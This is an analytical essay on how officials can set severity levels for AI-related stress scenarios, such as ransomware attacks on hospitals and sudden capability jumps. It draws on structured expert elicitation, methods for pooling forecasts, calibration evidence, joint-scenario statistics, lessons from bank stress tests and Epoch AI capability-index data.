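
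In the first round, each expert investigates the question alone and gives four numbers. These are the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Experts choose their own confidence level because earlier research found that doing so makes them less overconfident. The facilitator then rescales everyone's range to the same level, usually 80%. With *b* for the best guess, *l* and *u* for the lower and upper values, and *m* for the stated confidence in per cent, the new bounds are:

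- lower bound = *b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*m*
- upper bound = *b* + (*u* − *b*) × 80/*m*

Suppose an expert's best guess is 15 hospitals, and they are 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 22. Converting this to an 80% range moves each end a third further from the best guess, which gives a range of about 8 to 24.

The experts then see all the ranges in their group and discuss them on a call or by email. They do not have to agree, because the discussion is meant to catch misread questions and share evidence that some of them have missed. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator separately averages the best guesses, the lower bounds and the upper bounds.

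Discussion is worthwhile if only because it catches obvious mistakes. One participant in the reef study forecast 60 starfish per survey tow, then changed this to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The true figure was 0.14. In a small panel, an uncorrected forecast of 60 would have determined the upper percentiles by itself. Of the 44 people who changed their best guesses, 36 became more accurate. The study had no control group, though, so they might have improved just as much by reconsidering the questions without discussion.

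The protocol has one gap that matters for stress scenarios, which is that experts do not state how much of the 20% outside their 80% range lies above the upper bound. If half of it does, the upper bound is the 90th percentile, and the answers give no estimate of any higher percentile. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the four-part question to produce a full distribution, and that extra questions could provide one. The official should therefore ask directly, "What number of hospitals does the attack have only a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding?"

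### Cooke's classical model

In the reef study, IDEA gave every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. To identify them, the analyst adds calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For example, a panel of AI experts might forecast the test scores of a model due out next month.

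Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question. The analyst then calculates two scores from the calibration questions. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that an expert with perfectly judged percentiles would have done this badly by chance. Suppose there are ten calibration questions and the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range on four of them. If the ranges really were 90% ranges, four or more misses would happen only 1.3% of the time, so the expert scores poorly. (The full score also takes into account whether the true values fall evenly on either side of the expert's medians.)

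The second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background range. Without it, an expert could score well by giving very wide ranges for everything. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Accuracy affects the weights much more than information does, because in a typical study the best expert's accuracy score is more than 10,000 times the worst's. The result is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

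Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weights on 33 professional studies, each with 7 to 17 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the combined judgments on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

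They also checked whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times and compared the real panel's average accuracy with that of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would put the real panel in the top 5% in two or three of the 49 studies, but it landed there in 20. Some people therefore seem to be consistently better at this than others. This fits with the reef study, where some experts were better forecasters but nobody could have identified them from their CVs.

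Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but for stress scenarios it matters more that performance weights won mainly by giving more concentrated distributions. On the held-back questions, equal weights had better statistical accuracy, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. An official setting an upper percentile cares much more about whether the truth will exceed it than about whether the distribution is narrow, so 42 wins out of 49 overstates the benefit. In 12 of the 33 earlier studies, the weighted combination also matched the single best expert's forecast, which discards the disagreement among experts that a stress scenario needs.

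The classical model takes more work too. Hanea and Nane, who are sympathetic to it, call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. An official with a few weeks should probably use IDEA with equal weights, but still include some calibration questions to check whether the panel as a whole is overconfident.

### Three meanings of "the experts' 95th percentile"

Once the answers are in, the official has to turn several distributions into one number. Suppose five experts answer the hospital question. Their medians are 12, 14, 15, 17 and 25 hospitals, and each expert's distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 5. Each expert's own 95th percentile is then 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2 hospitals, above that expert's median. An official could reasonably describe any of the following as the experts' percentile:

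| What the official calculates | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median expert's own percentile | 21.4 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
| The average of the five experts' percentiles | 23.0 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| The percentile of the equally weighted mixture | 25.8 | 28.6 | 33.3 |

The first row reflects only the uncertainty of the median expert, whose median is 15. The row would be the same if the fifth expert had answered 250. In the second row, the fifth expert's answer raises the average, but the distribution around that average is no wider than any one expert's.

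To get the third row, the official averages probabilities instead of percentiles. For any number *x*, the official averages the five experts' probabilities that the attack will affect more than *x* hospitals. The mixture's 95th percentile is the *x* at which this average is 5%. At 28.6 hospitals, the fifth expert gives a 23% chance of a larger attack and the other four give 1% or less, which averages to 5%. The mixture therefore includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

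Disagreement between experts makes up 45% of the variance in this invented panel, which is close to the share in a real one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The mixture suits a stress scenario best. If the official has no reason to trust one expert over another, the chance that the attack hits more than 23 hospitals is about 17%. A scenario set at 23 hospitals, the median expert's 95th percentile, would be labeled "1 in 20" even though the panel's combined forecast gives something worse a 1 in 6 chance.

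Colson and Cooke also object that averaging percentiles produces distributions that are too narrow. They report that in 18 of the 33 studies, a test at the 5% level would reject those distributions as statistically inaccurate. However, the facilitators of the reef study also averaged percentiles, and after discussion the groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Averaging probably works when experts start with wide enough ranges and disagree mainly because somebody has misread the question. It works badly when they have different theories, because the average can be a future that none of them expects, as when one expert thinks AI progress is about to stall and another thinks it is about to accelerate.

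One person can determine the mixture's tail, which is its main weakness. Without the fifth expert, the 95th percentile falls from 28.6 to 23.2. The official should ask that expert for reasons before deciding anything. Perhaps the expert knows something the others overlooked, such as that 25 hospitals depend on one software supplier. The official can then describe how the severe outcome could happen, which a severe but plausible scenario requires. If the expert misread the question, a second round should correct the mistake. But the official should not drop an answer only because it is far from the others, and should report the level both with and without it.

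### Choosing the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile

The choice of percentile should depend on how the cost of being unprepared compares with the cost of preparing. Suppose keeping backup equipment ready for one more hospital costs £1 million over the life of the plan, and lacking it when an attack comes costs £20 million. The extra set is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 20, so the official should prepare up to the 95th percentile. The right level is the 90th percentile if being unprepared costs ten times as much as preparing, and the 99th if it costs a hundred times as much.

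The choice of percentile also depends on the number of scenarios. A government that prepares for twenty separate risks, each at its 95th percentile, should expect about one of them to turn out worse than its scenario. Officials who would treat that as a scandal need to either use a higher percentile or make sure ministers expect it.

This reasoning often points to the 99th percentile for AI, because some of the possible harms are enormous. But expert judgement has the least support at the 99th percentile, partly because checking it takes far more calibration questions than studies normally use. Suppose the truth exceeds an expert's "99th percentiles" 5% of the time instead of 1%. That expert would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten questions without a miss, meaning a true value above the stated percentile. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 1%, an analyst would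 need about 300 questions without a miss. A 95th percentile would need about 60, and a 90th about 30. The largest set of calibration questions in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had 48.

The other reason is that the 99th percentile usually comes from the analyst's choice of curve. An expert may give only a median of 15 and a 95th percentile of 23.2. A normal curve through those points has a 99th percentile of 26.6. A curve with heavier tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) fits them equally well and has a 99th percentile of 30.9. Asking the expert for the 99th percentile directly avoids choosing a curve, but few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 300.

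A sensible default is to set the main scenario at the mixture's 95th percentile and report the 90th beside it as the better-supported figure. If the costs justify a harsher scenario, the official can add a margin and label it as one. Calling the result a 99th percentile would imply that the panel knows more than it does.

### Overconfidence and the case for widening

This method assumes that the experts' distributions are about the right width, but they are usually too narrow. Of the 516 experts in the studies Cooke and colleagues reviewed, 383 failed a basic test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. If all 516 had judged their uncertainty perfectly, about 26 would have failed. Experts can fail by consistently guessing too high or too low as well as by giving narrow ranges, so the test does not measure overconfidence alone.

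The reef study measures this more directly. In the first round, participants' 80% ranges typically contained the truth 69% of the time. Men's ranges contained it 61% of the time and women's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges. After discussion, the groups improved from 69% to 77%, but only 13 questions could count towards the score, so this is the difference between nine correct ranges and ten. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get nine or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

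The obvious remedy is to widen the ranges. If 80% ranges contain the truth only 69% of the time and the distributions are normal, multiplying their width by 1.26 would bring them to 80%. For ranges as narrow as the men's, the factor is 1.49. The invented hospital panel shows what this does to a severity level:

| Widening factor | Median expert's 95th percentile | Mixture's 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
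| None | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| 1.26 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| 1.49 | 27.3 | 31.4 |

The mixture moves less because disagreement between the experts has already widened it. This is another reason to prefer the mixture, since the result depends less on whether the official chooses the right factor.

The objection to widening is that the factor is a guess. These two factors come from forecasts about a coral reef, and there is no particular reason to expect AI experts to be equally overconfident. The rescaling rule in IDEA has the same problem. It stretches a 60% range by a factor of 1.33 to make an 80% range, but a normal distribution would need 1.52. The protocol's designers use the simple rule mainly so that experts can compare their ranges, and they invite experts to change any result that does not match their beliefs. If an official widens the ranges after the panel has ended, the experts cannot make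 those corrections.

The objection is right, but leaving the ranges alone amounts to using a factor of 1, which assumes that AI experts are better calibrated than most of the experts researchers have tested. The official should calculate a factor from the panel's own answers to calibration questions if there are enough of them, and otherwise show the severity level under two or three factors.

### How forecasts of AI capability have fared

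Widening the forecast range helps when experts miss in both directions, but recent forecasts of AI capability have tended to be too low.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Members of the public gave 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By early May, about 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

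At that point, 3.1 hours was still below the experts' median forecast of 3.4. A median forecast should turn out too low about half of the time. Still, progress would have to nearly stop for the remaining seven months for this one to be right, and that would be surprising.

The panel missed by more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of the "hard" problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

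The test's organisers keep changing the problems, which complicates this comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and models may do worse on later sets, though the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or higher. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, that set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points. The same reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total, so the real advance was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

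In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. But the same general improvement in AI models raised scores on all five tests, so the results are not independent evidence. The institute also chose which results to highlight.

The evidence is too thin to calculate a correction, but it affects how an official should read a published forecast. The institute usually reports the median expert's figures, which leave out disagreement among experts. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, the median expert expected 33% by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. An official who used the median expert's figures to estimate the tail would have ignored the people who expected the fastest progress. For a capability jump, the official should use the mixture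 and check that its 95th percentile lies above a simple extrapolation of the trend.

### Forecasts of harm from AI

Forecasts of harm may have the opposite bias. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risk domains, including cyberattacks and weapons, false information, and unemployment. For each domain they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years, so 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of that level. In the second and third rounds, they saw the panel's earlier answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

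MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the definitions of the five levels. The table shows two of the ten types of harm that they cover:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
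| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 domains if current practices continued. For weapons and cyberattacks, their estimate was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 28%. That estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

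The severity scale partly explains these startling numbers. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use whichever reached the highest level. Someone who expected no deaths at all could therefore put points on "catastrophic" because of a total surveillance state or $100 billion in losses. The question also doesn't specify whether the losses must come from a single event. Many small frauds could add up to $100 billion over five years, but they wouldn't belong in a stress scenario as one attack.

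The published figures also make the panel look more united than it was, because they are average probabilities, equivalent to an equally weighted mixture of the experts' forecasts. If seven experts out of ten gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and three gave 60%, the average would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues do report that experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes.

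The choice of experts may have raised the numbers further. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents seem to have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. The experts then rated only the domains in which they claimed expertise, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. Someone who has spent years on AI-designed weapons knows more about them than an outsider, but may well have chosen the subject because it seemed frightening. The researchers acknowledge all of these problems, and add that their panellists were not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

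Nobody knows how large the effect is. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave AI catastrophes by 2030 a 0.01% to 0.35% chance, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, so a lower figure was inevitable. Saeri and colleagues also write that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. The Metaculus forecasting question they cite in support uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, a far lower bar for deaths. A factor of ten is also the difference between a 2% chance and a 20% chance, which for most planners would decide whether to write the scenario at all.

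An official could use the study to help decide which risks deserve a scenario, but could not take a severity level from it. For weapons and cyberattacks, the top level holds 21% of the probability, so it begins at the 79th percentile. The 95th percentile therefore lies above a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm, and the scale has no upper limit. Every affordable hospital plan would fail such a scenario. To get a usable level, the official would have to ask a panel a narrower question, such as how many hospitals would be affected and for how many days.

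## Checking that the parts of a scenario fit together

Suppose the panel answers both questions, and the official takes the 95th percentile of each answer, 29 hospitals and 30 days. Each figure has a 5% chance of being too low. If the number of hospitals and the length of the outage are independent, the chance that an attack exceeds both figures is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400. With a third independent value at its 95th percentile, such as the share of staff off sick, the chance of exceeding all three is 1 in 8,000, so an official who still called the scenario "1 in 20" would be wrong by a factor of 400.

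Planners can easily make this mistake because they usually set one value at a time. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) reports that clearing houses generally do this too, so the combined scenario does not have the same confidence level as its parts.

Real variables are seldom independent, though. An attack on many hospitals leaves fewer repair staff for each one, so large attacks probably last longer. If the two variables have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a joint normal distribution, both exceed their 95th percentiles about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often as independent variables would. The correlation could also be negative, perhaps because a gang that attacks many hospitals does less damage at each. At −0.5, the chance falls to about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000.

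Some severe values cannot occur together. Til Schuermann, in an essay on test design for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), notes that interest rates usually fall in a recession but rise when central banks fight inflation, so testing banks against both dangers takes at least two scenarios. He cites a suggestion of three to five scenarios per test. An official with two severe values that conflict should likewise write two scenarios.

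### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of how far a combination of values lies from the average is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of values in the scenario and μ is the list of their averages, so x − μ is how far each value is from its average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with each variable's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) The −1 means the matrix's inverse, and multiplying by it is the equivalent, for several variables, of dividing by the variance. The ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number. With one variable, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average.

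For two variables that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, the distance is √[(*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²)]. If both values are at their 95th percentiles, *a* and *b* are each 1.645, and 1.645² is about 2.706. At a correlation of 0.5, the distance is √[(2.706 − 2.706 + 2.706) / 0.75], or 1.90.

| Correlation | Chance that both values exceed their 95th percentiles | Mahalanobis distance | Chance of at least as much total damage |
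|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.90 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| −0.5 | 0.006% | 3.29 | 0.05% |

The last column assumes that an increase of one standard deviation in either variable does the same damage, and that the damage from the two adds up. Its probabilities are higher than those for exceeding both values because an attack on 40 hospitals for 20 days might do as much harm as one on 29 hospitals for 30 days. Planners usually care more about total harm, so this is often the better figure to report. Whichever figure the official reports, they should say which event it describes.

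### Searching for the worst plausible case

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, use the distance to search for scenarios instead of picking them by hand. The planner chooses a maximum distance *k*, and a computer searches every combination of values within it for the one with the worst expected loss. A larger *k* allows harsher but less plausible scenarios.

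They tested this on a model of 100 loans worth €1 million in total. Their hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, which was 5.42 standard deviations from the average in the model. For loans in Swiss francs to the riskier borrowers, this reduced expected profit only from €16,001 to €15,950. The search then found an equally plausible scenario with an expected loss of €98,101, in which the franc rose sharply against the euro and made the loans much more expensive to repay. The difference between the two results was about 11% of the loans' value, more than the 8% that regulators required the bank to hold as capital. For similar loans in euros, the hand-picked scenario was much closer to the worst case, since GDP was the main danger.

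The worst case also changed direction as *k* grew. At a distance of 2, the worst scenario for the riskier franc loans was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. At 4, it was a stronger franc, which caused defaults. A planner who found the worst mild scenario and enlarged it would have tested an even weaker franc and missed the defaults. At a distance of 4, changing the variables one at a time accounted for only about two-thirds of the loss. The rest appeared only when they moved together.

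The method also helps when a planner wants to fix only one value. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible value for every other variable is its expected value given the fixed one. If the number of hospitals is at its 95th percentile and the correlation is 0.5, the expected outage is 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82 standard deviations above average, or about the 79th percentile. The distance for the pair is then 1.645, the same as for the number of hospitals alone. This is a good default for the official, who would otherwise tend to make every value severe.

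A fixed distance works better than a fixed probability as the limit for the search. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who model the same bonds, one with 150 variables and one with 310. If both search the region that contains 95% of outcomes, the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large, only because the extra variables enlarge the region. However, a fixed distance doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile, because the share of outcomes within it shrinks as the planner adds variables.

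All this depends on the estimated distribution. If GDP growth were normally distributed, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would happen about once in 30 million years. Yet euro-area GDP fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. Summer and Breuer, who co-wrote it, later conceded part of the problem. Their *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests* (2019) criticises traditional tests for ignoring that distributions change in a crisis. *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) presents a newer version of the search, which looks for the worst distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. This allows for some error in the estimate, but the planner still needs an estimate to start from.

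### Going beyond the observed range

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) addresses the related problem of generating joint scenarios worse than any in the data. It uses large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with how very rare events come about. According to the theory, when an enormous loss occurs, it nearly always occurs in one of the least unlikely ways.

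The method stretches past observations without changing which combinations are most likely to cause a large loss. The planner picks a stretch factor *s* above 1, multiplies the largest value in each observation by *s*, and multiplies each smaller value *z* by *s* raised to the power log(1 + *z*) / log(1 + the largest value). With *s* = 2, an observation of 9 and 2 becomes 18 and about 2.8. The planner then keeps only the stretched observations whose loss exceeds the target.

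In a simulated reinsurance market, Deo compared this stretching method with a Gaussian copula, a common way to join separate distributions using their correlations. The target was a loss that only 1 in 1,000 outcomes exceeded. About 100 of the copula's 100,000 samples should have reached it, but none did. The copula had the correct distribution for each variable, but its correlations did not capture how strongly the extremes clustered. The stretching method came close to the true pattern of losses using at most 1,000 observations.

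These were simulations in which Deo knew the right answer. The theory also leaves out variables with power-law tails.

### What AI planners lack

Breuer and colleagues' method requires an estimated covariance matrix. Deo's requires past observations of all the variables together, from which a planner could estimate that matrix. Both also require a formula that turns a scenario into a loss. AI planners have none of these for a scenario that combines a capability jump, an attack and a failed response, because those events have not occurred together often enough to show how they are related.

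A handful of cases would barely help. Suppose the official finds ten past attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the number of hospitals and the length of the outage. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. The chance that both values exceed their 95th percentiles could then be from 0.1% to 2.9%.

The official can learn more by asking the panel a conditional question: "If the attack affects more than 29 hospitals, what is the chance that the outage lasts more than 30 days?" If the experts say 25%, the joint chance is 5% × 25%, or 1.25%. If they say 5%, they are treating the number of hospitals and the length of the outage as independent. The answer is still a judgement, but experts can debate it more easily than a correlation coefficient. The official can also do a simple version of the search without the mathematics, by writing a dozen rough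 scenarios that seem about equally plausible and checking which one damages the plan most.

### A severe shock with a mild response

A test will be easy if the planner assumes that everyone responds well, even when the parts of the scenario fit together. The Bank of England's 2021 test of eight large banks is a disputed example. Its scenario added a second slump to the 2020 pandemic recession. In it, world GDP fell by 9.6%, UK unemployment peaked at 11.9% and UK house prices fell by about a third. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2021) reports that the banks' combined capital ratio, their highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, fell by 5.5 percentage points to 10.5%. This was above the 7.6% hurdle, and no bank fell below its own hurdle.

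David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist who directs the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, finds this hard to believe. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), he calculates that the shock to world GDP was about seven standard deviations below its historical average. A similar shock a year earlier, in 2020, had caused markets to seize up until central banks intervened on a huge scale. Such shocks are clearly not as rare as "seven standard deviations" implies, but they are still far worse than a normal recession. Aikman also cites a measure based on share prices that put the banks' capital shortfall in a severe market fall at £50–60 billion, though he accepts that such measures are imperfect.

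The first of Aikman's two explanations is wishful thinking about how people and markets behave in a crisis. Most such tests leave out the chaotic failure of a large foreign bank or a collapse among other financial firms, and they assume that banks can still borrow, though at a higher price. Banks also know in advance when the worst will be over. Their loss models rely on data from fairly calm periods or from crises in which governments helped.

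The Bank of England's scenario document partly supports him. Shares fell only 20% in the scenario. Officials also chose smaller rises in companies' borrowing costs than in the 2019 test, partly because they assumed investors would expect markets to "remain functional". But other assumptions were harsh. The government gave no new support, banks had to keep lending, and some of the firms that owed them money defaulted.

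Aikman's second explanation is that the supervisor has a reason to want good results. The Bank of England supervises the banks it tests, so a bad result would suggest that it had let weaknesses persist. He contrasts the Bank with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which does not supervise banks. In the IMF's 2020 test, about 30% of the world's most important banks fell below a capital ratio of 8%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the IMF used a different scenario and group of banks. Aikman thinks the Bank's 2021 test looks like a "goal-seek exercise", meaning one designed to confirm a conclusion already reached, though he does not accuse officials of rigging the results.

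The result was so predictable for a less damning reason. In 2020 the Bank took the 5.2-point fall in capital that banks had survived in the 2019 test and worked backwards to find recessions that would cause it. It then based the 2021 scenario on one of them, so a fall of about 5 points was almost built in. The Bank openly described the test as a cross-check on its earlier judgement. The test could show whether the banks' detailed figures agreed with the earlier estimate, but it was poorly suited to finding a danger that both had missed.

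Lloyds Banking Group (2021) reported a capital ratio of 7.8% against a hurdle of 7.7%, after counting the actions its managers were assumed to take during the crisis. The margin was only 0.1 percentage points, so this result also depended on whether they would really take those actions.

Some people defend very severe scenarios as a deliberate correction for optimistic models. Aikman replies that this only strengthens the impression that officials are aiming for a reassuring result. He adds that repeated good news may encourage banks and investors to take more risk and give less attention to rare disasters.

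The defence works if a model understates every loss by the same proportion. If it reports half the true loss, a larger shock can bring the total back to about the right level. But if the model leaves out freezes in lending between banks, its results won't include one however far GDP falls. Banks may also offset a harsher scenario by changing their models. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and found that model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most.

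The hospital official could make the same mistake by raising the attack from 40 hospitals to 60 while still assuming that the outside contractor arrives on the first morning.

### Reviewing an AI scenario

A reviewer can find many of these faults without a covariance matrix, starting by checking the causal path. If a scenario goes straight from "a new model is much better at finding software flaws" to "forty hospitals lose their records", the writer has not explained how the attackers got the model, why its safeguards failed or what weakness the hospitals shared. Each missing step has its own probability. If three steps each have an even chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a 1 in 8 chance once it starts. The harm may be more likely than that, because other paths could also lead to it.

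Timing is easiest to check on a calendar. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March, a gang uses it on 3 March, and officials receive the results of a six-week safety test on 10 March. The officials must have started the test before the release, so the scenario has to explain how they got access. In a capability-jump scenario, a writer may speed up the AI but forget that people still need time to meet, read reports and get legal advice. If a committee meets every three months and the model improves every two weeks, the reviewer should leave the mismatch in, because the exercise ought to expose it.

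Next, the reviewer lists all the help the plan relies on and crosses out whatever the scenario has removed. The contractor may be busy at other hospitals. Staff may be unable to phone one another if the phones run on the network the gang attacked. An AI tool for repairing software is no use if officials have just ordered its developer to shut the model down. Money and Banking's *Are European Stress Tests Stressful Enough* argues that each bank should have to survive without help and without selling assets or raising new capital. That would be too strict for hospitals, which normally share patients and staff in an emergency, but the plan should still name each source of help and explain why it would be available.

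The hardest fault to detect is a value chosen because the plan could cope with it. If the outage lasts three days and the hospital has enough paper forms for four, the reviewer should ask who chose three days, whether they had already seen the plan, and whether they would be blamed if the plan failed. The reviewer can then rerun the exercise at five and ten days. Aikman similarly recommends that banks report how their capital responds to a range of separate shocks instead of a single scenario. If the plan passes at three days and fails at five, and nobody has evidence that three is more realistic, the exercise has not shown that the plan works.

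## Setting the level for a capability jump

The official's second scenario begins when a company finds that its newest model is far more capable than the last one. No past crisis shows how large the jump in the scenario should be, and the expert panels described earlier have tended to guess low. But researchers have measured the capabilities of hundreds of AI models since 2023, so the official can at least see how large past jumps were.

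### Choosing a scale

The same jump can seem larger or smaller depending on the units. The table shows a jump of about six months' progress on four scales. The last row is an invented example, since no fixed number of points makes a given task possible.

| Scale | The jump | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The best model gains 7 points | Analysts who track the trend |
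| Task length | The time horizon rises from 16 to 42 hours | Companies deciding how long a model may work unsupervised |
| Months of trend progress | The model expected in June arrives in December | Regulators and testers who work to a timetable |
| Tasks newly possible | A model breaks into a hospital network without expert help | Hospitals, banks and police forces |

Index points are the easiest to compare with the past, but they mean little to a hospital manager. Epoch AI makes them concrete by fitting an S-shaped curve for each standard test, which shows a model's expected score at each index value. A few points turn failure into success in the steep middle of a curve but change almost nothing at either end. The same 7 points could therefore greatly improve performance on one task and barely affect it on another.

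Stating the jump in months is more useful for anyone who plans by timetable. If a testing team needs eight weeks and expected the model in June, it can work out which tests would not be ready if the model arrived the previous December. But converting points to months depends on the assumed rate of progress. Seven points is six months of progress at 14 points a year and 14 months at 6 points a year.

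A hospital mostly needs to know which tasks have become possible. These tasks can't be ranked by percentile, because a model either can do a task or can't, and nobody counts how many new tasks each model can do. The official can instead set the level as a number of months, then ask a specialist which of the tasks that matter to the plan would become possible.

Planners who worry about AI speeding up its own development can set severity by how much it speeds up AI research. The tenfold speed-up in Wasil and colleagues' scenario used to be hard to judge, but there is now a rough comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counts AI research as automated once AI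 can make the whole process at least three times faster. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a fictional company whose AI speeds up its research 50-fold. A tenfold speed-up is therefore severe, at about five times the level reported at Anthropic, but it is not the most extreme published case.

Whatever the scale, the scenario also needs to specify how much warning officials get and how many people gain access. A model that officials can test for two months before release poses a different problem from one that anyone can use on the day officials hear of it. Records on the index give some idea of how long a developer keeps an ability to itself. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, take longer to catch up. GLM-5.2,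 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 152 in June 2026, a score the best closed model had passed seven months earlier.

Falling prices can also widen access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the company's November model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A gang that could afford one attempt with the old model could afford three with the new one, even if it scored no higher.

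### Three levels on the Epoch index

Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the faster rate is reasonably secure but the slower rate is less certain.

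From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models in Epoch's table scored higher than everything before them. That gives 17 steps between records. The median step was 2.0 points, and two were far larger. OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 three months later. (Epoch puts reasoning models in a series of their own, so o1's step is the largest within either of its series.) The official could build three levels from this record:

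| Level | Rise over the previous record | Progress at 14 points a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large but familiar | 3.2 points | 2.7 months | Largest step since o1 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) |
| Worst in the record | 6.6 points | 5.7 months | o1-mini, September 2024 |
| Beyond the record | 13 points | 11 months | Judgement |

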